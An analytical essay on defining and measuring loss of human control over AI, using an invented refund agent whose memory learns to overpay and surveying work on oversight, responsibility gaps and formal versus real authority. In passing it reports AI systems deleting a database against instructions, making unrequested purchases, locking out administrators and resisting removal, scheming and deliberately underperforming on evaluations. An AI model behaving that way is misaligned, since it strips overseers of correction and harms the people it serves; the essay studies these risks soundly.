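Having enough responses doesn't help a manager who can't tell which one to use. A manager who knows only whether the refund bill went up or down, and who follows a fixed rule, will use at most two of the eight responses, and at least 32 outcomes remain. Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will actually do. They argue that Ashby's law requires effective variety. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard still fails if someone has set it never to run at full power, or if it measures the temperature only once a year.

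The condition on the law often fails to hold. If the manager cares only that no faulty entry survives, emptying the memory produces that one outcome from all 64 starting points, and the formula sets no limit. But emptying the memory also deletes every sound entry. A blunt response can therefore cope with a great deal of variety if somebody is willing to accept the loss, and the law constrains the manager when they want to keep what the agent has usefully learned.

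Ashby's count also gives all outcomes equal weight. Eight leftover outcomes might all be slightly clumsy replies, or one might be the lesson that costs $1,800 a day. Someone has to say what the shop is trying to achieve before we can know whether the remaining variety matters.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Most definitions of losing control of AI are about the AI itself. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Chin and colleagues instead start from what people want, defining control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that aren't already inevitable, and to "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states.

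Each part of the definition rules out some cases. The sunrise is reliable, but nobody controls it, because it would come anyway. People don't control whether they win a fair lottery, because they can't win it reliably. A farmer who can't cook goes hungry even after a great harvest, so power over a field isn't enough if the goal is to eat.

The definition distinguishes the party that sets a goal from the means it uses to reach it. At the shop, the manager sets the goals, and the means include the agent, the staff and the payment system. The party can also be a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for being in control.

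| Requirement | How it fails | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | People can't agree on a goal, keep choosing unreachable ones, or can't drop one that no longer makes sense | The manager wants to stop rewarding high ratings, but the software accepts no other score |
| A working loop | Sensing, deciding or intervening breaks down | The ratings don't show whether the shop owed the refund |
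| Requisite variety | The available responses are too few, too weak, too slow or never used | One manager can't read hundreds of new entries a day |
| Aligned sub-goals | Part of the means works against the purpose of the whole | The memory collects whatever earns stars, while the shop wants to pay what it owes |

The refund agent fails most clearly on the last requirement. Chin and colleagues give the human example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of pushing its staff too hard to open additional accounts for each customer. Staff opened many fake accounts. Like the shop, the bank rewarded a number that stood in for what it wanted. The requirements also conflict with each other. Strict rules keep a subordinate aligned, but they remove some of the responses the subordinate might need when something unexpected happens. An agent that may only recite the refund policy will never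 pay a customer by mistake, but it also can't help someone whose parcel arrived on time with the wrong lamp inside.

On this account, control is always relative to a party and a goal. In June the shop may be fully in control of answering every customer within an hour, but not of paying only what it owes. If its profits are large enough, it may still be in control of staying in business. A party can lose control of a lower-level goal without losing control of the higher-level one, just as a delivery company can lose a truck and send the parcels on in another.

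If control means reaching one's goals, people can lose it without anyone else gaining power, although loss of control is often imagined as a transfer of power from humans to an AI system. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Neither seller could sell the book at that price, and neither program had taken charge of anything. Courts face a similar problem when AI makes fake evidence easy to produce but checking it remains hard. A court must then deal with more variety without any more capacity, so it gets worse at establishing what happened, even though no machine has acquired a judge's powers.

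The means of control can also shrink. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring again. Chin and colleagues suggest that the company had lost some of its capacity to handle customers' problems. This could happen without the chatbots gaining any control, though the paper allows that an AI system with sufficiently goal-directed behaviour could itself be in control of something, so control could also pass from people to an AI system.

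The definition's weakness is that people can satisfy it by lowering their goals. Suppose the manager looks at the June figures and decides that the shop's goal was always to have contented customers. The agent achieves that reliably, so the shop is in control again, even though nobody has changed the code. Chin and colleagues can reply that the new goal must still serve higher ones, such as staying solvent, and that people lose control of those if it doesn't. This helps when the higher goals are firm. But under the paper's definition, what counts as "reliable" and "plausible" depends on each party and its circumstances. The paper also says explicitly that control implies nothing about whether the goals are good, so the definition doesn't protect the supplier who pays for the refunds.

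### Meaningful human control

Philosophers came to the subject through questions of responsibility. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Diplomats at the United Nations took it up the following year. They worried that a weapon might choose its own targets and leave nobody responsible for the deaths. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on is present and has some influence, but few people would say that soldier meaningfully controls the weapon.

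*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, is that someone can always trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who is in a position to understand the system and bear responsibility for it.

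Whether a system tracks something depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on its test pictures. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the classifier was detecting the snow. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking wolves. The refund agent has a similar fault. The manager could test it by changing one fact in a complaint, so that the parcel is two days late instead of twelve. If the agent refunds both versions, it is responding to customers' disappointment rather than to their right to a refund, even if every customer that week happened to have that right.

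Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system without this kind of responsiveness isn't under meaningful human control, even if it works efficiently and achieves worthy goals. They compare it to a person acting under the influence of a strong drug, whose mind still causes their behaviour but doesn't guide it by reasons.

Tracing assigns responsibility for an outcome to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose earlier to drink. At the shop, the obvious candidate for the earlier choice is the manager's decision in March to switch the memory on. Whether tracing succeeds depends on what the manager could have known. If the software's documentation explained that often-used lessons move into the opening instructions, the manager had a chance to see the danger. If the designers hid this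 or never thought of it, responsibility moves to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such a check possible. With an adaptive agent, a single check in March can't discharge the user's duty, because the agent has changed by June.

The conditions don't require the operator to be the one in control. The reasons that count may be a programmer's or a legislator's, so the shop's agent could be under meaningful human control even if the shop doesn't have that control. A system under meaningful human control can also pursue bad ends. Liu and Xu report that the term "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and that international humanitarian law doesn't include it.

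To apply the idea to AI that acts by itself, Liu and Xu recently proposed sorting decisions by risk. AI may make low-risk decisions alone, as in basic customer support, and may make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate. Humans decide when the risk is high, as in surgery. This can work for a system that stays the same. At the shop, though, each refund is a low-risk decision, and the harm comes from thousands of small updates that no one would rate as higher risk.

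*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem of accumulation with the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each message, she gains little from having the secretary. If she looks only at weekly totals, she won't notice that it has been curt with students or careless with unpublished results. The paper builds on a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on one act at one moment, and distal reasons, which are the longer-term plans and values behind it. For example, a self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

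Baum and colleagues propose that the researcher state her distal reasons in advance, as a set of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these reasons. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she must answer for what the agent does, whether or not she was at fault. This makes tracing responsibility to a person much more reliable than in the shop's case, where it depends on who read which manual.

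The shop's manager could write such a document, telling the agent to pay what the shop owes, not to make suppliers bear the cost of goodwill, and to refer any unusual run of refunds to staff. This would be better than a $100 ceiling, but it can guide an adaptive agent only if the agent's own lessons can't displace it. The shop's software puts popular lessons in the opening instructions, where the manager's document would probably go too. The model would then have to reconcile "pay what the shop owes" with "disappointed customers give five stars after a refund". The manager would need to keep the document where the memory software can't write, and test whether the agent follows the document or its own lessons.

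### An agent that nobody can correct

By June the shop does not meet any of these definitions of control, at least for refunds. The definitions give different results in another case. Suppose the company that built the shop's software has closed, and nobody can change the agent's memory, instructions or ceiling any more. The agent has nevertheless learned to pay customers exactly what the shop owes them, and it does so week after week.

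An engineer who defines control as a loop would say that the manager has lost control, since the manager can watch but can't intervene. Barrett and colleagues list a similar case among their routes to loss of control, in which an AI system understands the intended objectives better than its supervisor does and ignores an instruction because obeying would be dangerous. Ashby's law doesn't settle whether the manager is in control. The agent evidently has enough responses for the complaints it receives, and the law applies regardless of who supplies them.

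The paper by Chin and colleagues distinguishes being in control of a particular goal from being in control generally, and it accepts that people can be in control of a goal they no longer find desirable. By this definition, the shop controls its refunds but isn't in control generally, because it can't reset the goal. Even its control over refunds is doubtful. The paper counts a goal as a foregone conclusion if it will come about through inaction, and correct refunds will now go out whatever the manager does. The shop set this goal and reached it by installing the agent, but today the goal looks like a foregone conclusion.

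Whether the agent is under meaningful human control depends on how it would respond to changes that haven't happened yet. A new consumer law might, for example, entitle customers to a refund after five days' delay instead of ten. If the agent would take in the new rule and start paying at five days, it tracks the relevant reasons. If it would carry on at ten days, it fails to track them, and it was already failing while every refund was correct, just as the wolf detector was. The two conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't expressly require that anyone be able to override the agent. Liu and Xu define the term to include effective intervention, so they would reject the agent either way.

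The disagreement is over whether control means getting what one wants or being able to change what one wants and have the system follow. The difference hardly matters for a shop whose goals, customers and legal obligations never change, but real shops change their prices, suppliers and goals. That is a good reason to define control as setting and reaching goals, and to give full weight to the definition's requirement that people can reset them. This definition explains why the agent that can't be corrected is worrying even while it performs perfectly, and why a manager with a working off switch and a ruinous refund bill isn't in control. Oversight, meaning watching a system and being able to correct it, is then one means to control and can't replace it. Tracking remains useful as a test of whether today's good results will continue when circumstances change.

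### Control in several hands

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that control comes in degrees and has several dimensions, which different people may hold. It can be direct, as when a driver turns the wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger asks a chauffeur to turn. It can be more or less robust, depending on how wide a range of circumstances it holds in. It also involves at least five other things, which different people have at the shop.

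| Dimension | Who has it at the shop in June |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour fits one's wishes | Mostly customers who would like a refund |
| Understanding the agent | The developer, in part, for the model; the manager for the shop's terms |
| Monitoring it | The manager, through ratings and bills; the supplier sees only deductions |
| Intervening often and precisely | The manager, by editing the memory; customers, with every rating |
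| Changing or stopping it | The manager for the agent; the developer for the model |

A person who held all of these to the full, in every circumstance, would have what Nyholm calls the maximum amount of control, which is one way to read "full control". Usually nobody has that much. Many people may each have a small share without belonging to an organisation that has divided the work between them, as with the shop's customers and its manager. Customers intervene in the agent's behaviour more often than anyone else, though most of them probably don't realise it and think they are only being polite.

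Nyholm doesn't say how to weigh the dimensions against each other, and adding them up would be misleading. The manager could understand the agent thoroughly, monitor it daily and know exactly what the shop wants, and still be unable to correct it if edits to the memory don't take effect. The dimensions also support each other only when the same person holds them or when the people who hold them talk to each other. The supplier notices in the first week that deductions have jumped but can't change the agent, while the manager, who can change it, sees pleased customers. A phone call between them might give the shop more control over the agent than another software setting would.

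## What "no human retains full control" can mean

"No human retains full control" is true of the refund agent in June, but it was already true in March, when nobody had much reason to worry. People use the phrase to make at least four claims, some of which hold in any large organisation, while others would describe an emergency.

| Short name | Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs everything | No single person controls everything about the system | $\neg\exists p\,\forall o\; C(p,o)$ |
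| Nobody alone secures the outcome | No single person controls a given important outcome | $\neg\exists p\; C(p,o^{*})$ |
| No working procedure | No group acting through existing procedures controls that outcome | $\neg\exists G\; C(G,o^{*})$ |
| No affordable way back | No group could regain control of it at a bearable cost | $\neg\exists G\; K(G,o^{*})\le B$ |

$C(p,o)$ means that person $p$ can reliably bring about outcome $o$ using existing powers and procedures. $G$ is any group of one or more people, and $o^{*}$ is the important outcome. $K$ is what a group would have to give up to gain control of that outcome, which is zero if it already has control, and $B$ is the most that people could bear to give up. The symbols $\neg\exists$ and $\forall$ mean "there is no" and "for every".

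Each claim implies the ones above it. If people can't regain control without unacceptable losses, then no group has control now, because a group that already had it wouldn't need to give up anything to get it. If no group has a working procedure, no single person has one. And someone who can't secure one important outcome doesn't control everything. The reverse implications don't hold, as four versions of the shop show.

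In the first version, the developer can replace the model but can't edit the shop's memory, and the manager can edit the memory but can't change the model's weights, so nobody controls the whole system. Still, the manager alone can make sure that no single refund exceeds $100, because the software enforces that limit.

It is harder to ensure that the shop pays only the refunds it owes. Suppose a warehouse clerk has the delivery records but can't edit the agent's memory. No one person can secure this outcome, but the shop has a procedure that works. Every Friday the clerk marks the refunds that weren't owed, the manager deletes the memory entries that led to them, and the agent's errors fall back to their March level.

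In a third version, the software rebuilds its lessons every night from old conversations, so whatever the manager deletes on Friday is back on Saturday. The shop has no working procedure, because the meeting no longer achieves anything and switching the agent off would also stop the refunds that the shop does owe. But the shop can still afford to regain control. For $5,000, it could have temporary staff answer customers for two weeks while it installs software without a memory. Since the agent is giving away $1,800 a day, that would pay for itself in three days.

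A year later, the shop has moved all its order records into the same software and lost everyone who knew how to handle a complaint. Going back would cost more than the business is worth. But a consumer authority might find the closure of one shop bearable. Anyone who claims that control can't be regained therefore has to specify whose costs they are counting.

No one person runs everything in any hospital or ministry. It is also common, and often deliberate, that no one can secure an outcome alone, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment. Chin and colleagues give the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a collective of mathematicians formed in France in the 1930s. Its members met regularly and criticised every draft together, and the group reached its goals without one person in charge.

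The claims become alarming at the point where people can no longer combine their shares of control. An organisation that lacks a working procedure for something important needs to find one quickly. If it has no practical way to restore control, it may never regain it. An adaptive system can move people from one of these situations to the next without anyone deciding that it should. In the third version of the shop example, the manager and the clerk had the same powers as before, but those powers no longer worked.

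### Whether there was any control to lose

Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, objects to the idea of losing control, arguing that "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee, an engineer, rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. He argues that technology evolves, with engineers supplying mutations, mostly by recombining tools that others made, and the surrounding culture determining which survive. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, in which boatbuilders in Brittany copy the boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee also questions who "we" are, since he finds the idea of 7.8 billion people jointly controlling anything absurd.

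This describes the refund agent quite well. The software supplies variations, customers' star ratings select among them, and nobody designed the lesson about disappointed customers. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument changes the meaning of "control". It shows that nobody ever had complete control over where technology goes, but people can also lose partial control. The shop never had complete control, yet it lost a great deal of what it had. In March, it refunded 4 of every 100 customers who were owed nothing, so it reached its goal 96% of the time. By June, it was refunding 60 of every 100 disappointed customers.

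Lee more or less accepts the premise of this reply. He ends by saying that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If so, we can ask whether the same nudge changes the process as much this year as it did last year. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec express a similar scepticism. They hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and they recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how the system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who does this and reliably gets the results they want is in control, "imperfectly, but meaningfully". If we refuse to call this control, we can't describe the difference between a government that can steer its economy a little and one that can't steer it at all.

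Because of this objection, people who speak of loss have to name a starting point. Suppose the clerks who handled refunds before the agent arrived wrongly paid 10 customers in 100. Then the shop gained control when it installed the agent and lost it again by June. Someone who compares June only with March will miss the earlier gain. The objection is right about some things. The shop never controlled what customers tell their friends about it, so it can't have lost that control to the agent.

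In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), Lee had already written that the argument wouldn't reassure people who fear losing control of AI.

### Measuring how bad a loss is

A comparison over time measures the loss of control for one person and one goal. Governments also want to know how bad a loss is for society, and two recent scales are meant to measure this.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on AI risks. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of losing control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They judge a scenario by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Interrupting a scenario means both preventing the AI system from doing further harm and halting the harm already under way, but not repairing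 damage already done.

The scale has three parts:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. One coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
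- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues don't regard deviation as loss of control, although they think some cases may be early warnings of it.

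To plot the scenarios, they turn damage of $D$ dollars into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

On this logarithmic scale, $550 trillion scores 100 and the $1.4 billion line scores 62. If the shop's agent gives away $1,800 a day for a year, the total is $657,000, which scores 39. The logarithm makes the gap look small, but it would take about 2,130 such shops to reach the line. That could happen if they all used the same software, and each manager would see only what looked like a bad year at their own shop.

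The method's weak point is that Stix and colleagues use one estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. They think the two are nearly equivalent for their 12 scenarios, and they invite others to find better measures. But a harm can be permanent even if it causes little economic damage. The shop that cannot afford to go back, for example, has permanently lost control but still counts as a deviation.

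*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, grades the warning signs instead of the damage. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only resembled the intended one in training, and gradual drift. It sets five warning levels above a baseline.

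| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
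| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The schema also has a threshold beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. This is close to the question of whether people can make the system safe again without unacceptable losses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that the indicators have appeared in production as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1 according to their table.

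Neither scale measures who has lost control. For example, two failures that each cost $10 billion would get the same score on the Playbook's graph, even if a government agency chose not to stop the first when it could have done so within an hour, and nobody could have stopped the second. Only the second shows that people had no working procedure. Stix and colleagues also exclude the gradual disempowerment of humans because it is so uncertain, and they warn that control can slip away before anyone can say when it was lost.

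The warning levels are also vague about people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control by what "the human operator" can no longer prevent, constrain or revert. At the shop, the operator could be the manager or the company that runs the software. If only the company can delete the faulty lesson, whether control has been lost depends on which of them counts as the operator. The small supplier who bears the cost of refunded items is neither, so the definition leaves out any control the supplier has lost. Because the levels mostly track what AI systems do, a company whose staff stopped checking a well-behaved agent could stay at level 0 while losing the ability to correct it.

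Of the definitions that Stix and colleagues compare, the one in the *International AI Safety Report* is clearest about whose control must be lost. It requires that AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This means at least that there is no working procedure for regaining control. Stix and colleagues point out that the definition leaves open whether it also covers cases where the path is clear but ruinously expensive.

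### Transfer, sharing and blame

People can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it, as happened to the two booksellers with the $23 million book. Control can also pass to someone or something else. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *to* AI, in which people cede decisions or can't resist, from loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets around the measures meant to contain it. They illustrate the difference with the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, while the political system developed behaviour that nobody, including its leaders, fully controlled.

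In the invented shop case, control would have passed to the agent if it had kept raising its own ceiling and reliably defeated the manager's attempts to lower it. That does not happen in this case, where the faulty lesson spreads without the agent planning it.

Control can also be shared. The manager and the warehouse clerk each hold part of what the shop needs, and together they have all of it as long as they meet on Fridays. If the clerk leaves and nobody takes over the delivery records, the shop loses control even though the manager's powers haven't changed.

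None of this settles who is to blame. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another hadn't checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, uses the case to illustrate the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much blame belongs to each. A learning machine may raise the harder problem that nobody is responsible at all.

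### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. The argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility along with it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
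3. A learning machine changes its rules while it works. Its behaviour comes to depend on surroundings that the manufacturer couldn't foresee, and no manual can describe it.
4. Such a machine learns partly by trial and error, so some of its errors are necessary to how it works and aren't defects.
5. People often can't supervise it, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
6. So there is a growing class of actions that neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls well enough for us to blame them fairly.

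Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The programmers may have chosen a sound method and implemented it correctly. They may even be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but they still couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait.

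Matthias thinks blameless accidents already happen. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost. He worries that such cases will multiply, because he thinks people won't give up machines that do what simpler ones can't.

Matthias makes an exception for programs that store knowledge as explicit symbols, because people can inspect and correct them. The refund agent's memory is readable text, so the manager could in principle find the sentence "Disappointed customers give five stars after a refund" and delete it. But a neural network still determines how the agent uses the text, and the memory grows by hundreds of entries a day, so being able to read and edit it gives the manager less control than it might seem to.

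### Replies to the gap

The chapter in Smuha's handbook disputes the first step. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car at that moment, but most of us would hold him responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to take it. The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. On this account, responsibility requires that someone helped to cause the harm, could weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might happen. It doesn't require control over events once they have begun.

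The disagreement is about what a person must be able to foresee. Matthias requires control over the particular act, and says that a statistical prediction, such as that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, is no use for assigning responsibility. The chapter requires only that people can foresee the kind of harm. I think the chapter's view is more convincing, because we often blame people for taking risks without expecting them to predict the day and place of the accident. But the chapter explicitly allows that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

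The size of that remaining gap depends on what people know. In 2004, few could have expected a customer service program to learn from ratings that it should hand out money. Since Shao and colleagues published their tests in 2025, a company that sells software with a memory has had good reason to expect this, though it is less obvious that a shop manager should have read the tests.

The chapter also argues that even if there is a gap, it might not matter much. If blame is meant to prevent a repetition, a programmer can repair the system without anyone being punished. If it is meant to affirm a victim's worth, a funeral can do that too. This argument is weaker for adaptive systems because somebody must be able to make a lasting repair, and in the third version of the shop, what the system learned comes back every night.

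Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, later proposed five criteria for giving such machines a purely legal responsibility. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a cruder version of the idea. Air Canada had tried to blame its chatbot for telling a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Making a chatbot liable would do little to compensate a passenger because, unlike the airline, it has no money.

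Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that human judgment can't be removed from AI systems that serve human purposes. They begin with a short proof. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same internal record, but in one the system has kept to its goal and in the other it has drifted from it. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

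The shop has this problem whenever its memory contains "Late parcel, refunded $25, five stars". The entry looks the same whether or not the shop owed the refund, and only the delivery records show whether it did. Li and colleagues call the point where such outside information or judgment enters a system an anchor. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep a fixed goal forever, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do. Some checking must therefore happen while the system runs.

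Nothing so far requires a human. A sensor or a database can supply the missing facts, and Li and colleagues accept that checking can be automated once people have validated it. But they also claim that somebody has to authorise the goal and decide when it changes, and that in a system that serves human purposes, this authority must trace back to people or institutions. This seems right, but it follows from what it means to serve someone's purposes, not from the proof. It is a requirement on how people should build such systems, and it doesn't stop anyone from building a system whose goals nobody reviews. Li and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether the person in charge is entitled to set the goal.

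Their argument partly answers Matthias, since wherever people meet the requirement, someone set the goal and can be asked about it. That person doesn't necessarily deserve the blame. Li and colleagues hold that responsibility must match actual control, and that whoever signs off on a system needs the evidence, time and power to refuse. On their account, a manager who approves the agent's memory without seeing the delivery records has authorised it, but that isn't enough to make the manager responsible.

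## Keeping the right to decide without the means to decide

Suppose the shop's agent can't pay refunds above $100 itself, so it writes a recommendation and the manager approves or refuses it. The manager makes the final decision, but a manager who doesn't know when the parcel arrived will probably approve whatever the agent recommends.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper attributes the gap between them to differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Company executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny, and a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

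### Who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has formal authority and a subordinate proposes what to do. The possible courses of action look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what each option is worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. An informed principal picks the option they prefer. If only the subordinate is informed, the principal approves the proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they take no action.

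| Who is informed | What happens | Probability | $E=0.6$, $e=0.7$ | $E=0.05$, $e=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | The principal decides | $E$ | 60% | 5% |
| Only the subordinate | The principal approves the proposal | $(1-E)e$ | 28% | 90% |
| Neither | Nothing | $(1-E)(1-e)$ | 12% | 5% |

The first pair of numbers might describe the shop soon after it installed the agent. The second might describe it a year later, when the agent has dealt with thousands of complaints and the manager hardly looks at them. The manager can still refuse any refund above $100, but the share of cases that the agent decides in practice has risen from 28% to 90%.

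The cost of this shift depends on how well the agent's choices suit the shop. The principal's expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$B$ is the value of the principal's preferred outcome, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of getting informed. Aghion and Tirole call $\alpha$ congruence. It is the average share of $B$ that the principal gets when the subordinate chooses. In the simplest version, each of the subordinate's choices is either exactly what the principal wanted or worth nothing to the principal, so $\alpha$ is how often the two agree.

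Let the best outcome be worth 100, and leave out the cost of getting informed. If the agent's choice suits the manager 80% of the time, the expected value falls from about 82 to 77:

$$60 + 0.28 \times 80 \approx 82, \qquad 5 + 0.90 \times 80 \approx 77$$

If it suits the manager only 30% of the time, the value falls from about 68 to 32:

$$60 + 0.28 \times 30 \approx 68, \qquad 5 + 0.90 \times 30 \approx 32$$

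So the shift stays nearly invisible while the agent's goals match the manager's. A manager who loses five points of value but saves most of the work of checking may even be better off. But if the agent later changes, so that its choices suit the shop 30% of the time instead of 80%, the value to a manager who checks 5% of cases drops from 77 to 32. For a manager who still checks 60% of cases, with the same well-informed agent, it drops only from 90 to 71. Checking a good agent therefore protects the shop in case the agent gets worse, even if the checks seem like wasted effort at the time.

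Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a manager overrules an agent, though they warn that the agent may avoid proposing what the manager would reject. The count can also make a bad agent look better than a good one if the bad agent's manager is inattentive. In the model, the manager overrules the agent when both are informed and they disagree, which has probability $Ee(1-\alpha)$. A careful manager with a good agent ($E=0.6$, $e=0.7$, $\alpha=0.8$) overrules about 8% of the time, while an inattentive manager with a bad agent ($E=0.05$, $e=0.95$, $\alpha=0.3$) overrules only about 3% of the time.

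### Why a sensible manager checks less

Nobody has to be lazy for $E$ to fall. The principal in the model investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$$

The left side is what the principal gains by being informed rather than relying on the agent. This gain shrinks as the agent becomes better informed, so the principal has less reason to check the agent. With $\alpha=0.8$, the gain falls from 44 when the agent is informed 70% of the time to 24 when it is informed 95% of the time.

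If the effort of checking rises with the square of $E$ and the manager started at $E=0.6$, the agent's improvement alone would bring $E$ down to about 0.33, which is only part of the fall to 0.05. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss whose attention has to cover several subordinates. If the manager supervises six or seven such agents instead of one, each gets an $E$ of about 0.05. A better agent and a fairly ordinary increase in workload are therefore enough to produce the whole fall. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee reliably without too much fatigue, and on these invented numbers even seven would be too many.

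Urgency also lowers $E$. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with less time to decide investigates less thoroughly, and that a principal who trusts the subordinate enough approves without checking. When a customer is waiting in a chat window, the manager has a minute or two to decide.

All of this is reasonable as long as the manager is right about $\alpha$. If the agent's choices now suit the shop only 30% of the time, the gain from being informed is about 72, three times what the manager thinks. But the manager would have to check more refunds to find that out, and has decided that checking isn't worth it.

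### How far an AI agent fits the model

The subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model care about perks and careers, but the model also applies to an AI agent that wants nothing, as long as its choices differ from the manager's. At the shop, the star ratings cause that difference. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified objective can still lead them away from what people intended. They add that some models have shown something closer to a hidden agenda in controlled tests, for instance by deliberately underperforming on evaluations.

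The agent can also gain real authority without making the final choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI that supports managers' decisions, and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs. If the agent asks the manager to choose between a $150 refund and a $200 refund for a broken lamp, the manager makes a real choice but may never consider sending a new lamp.

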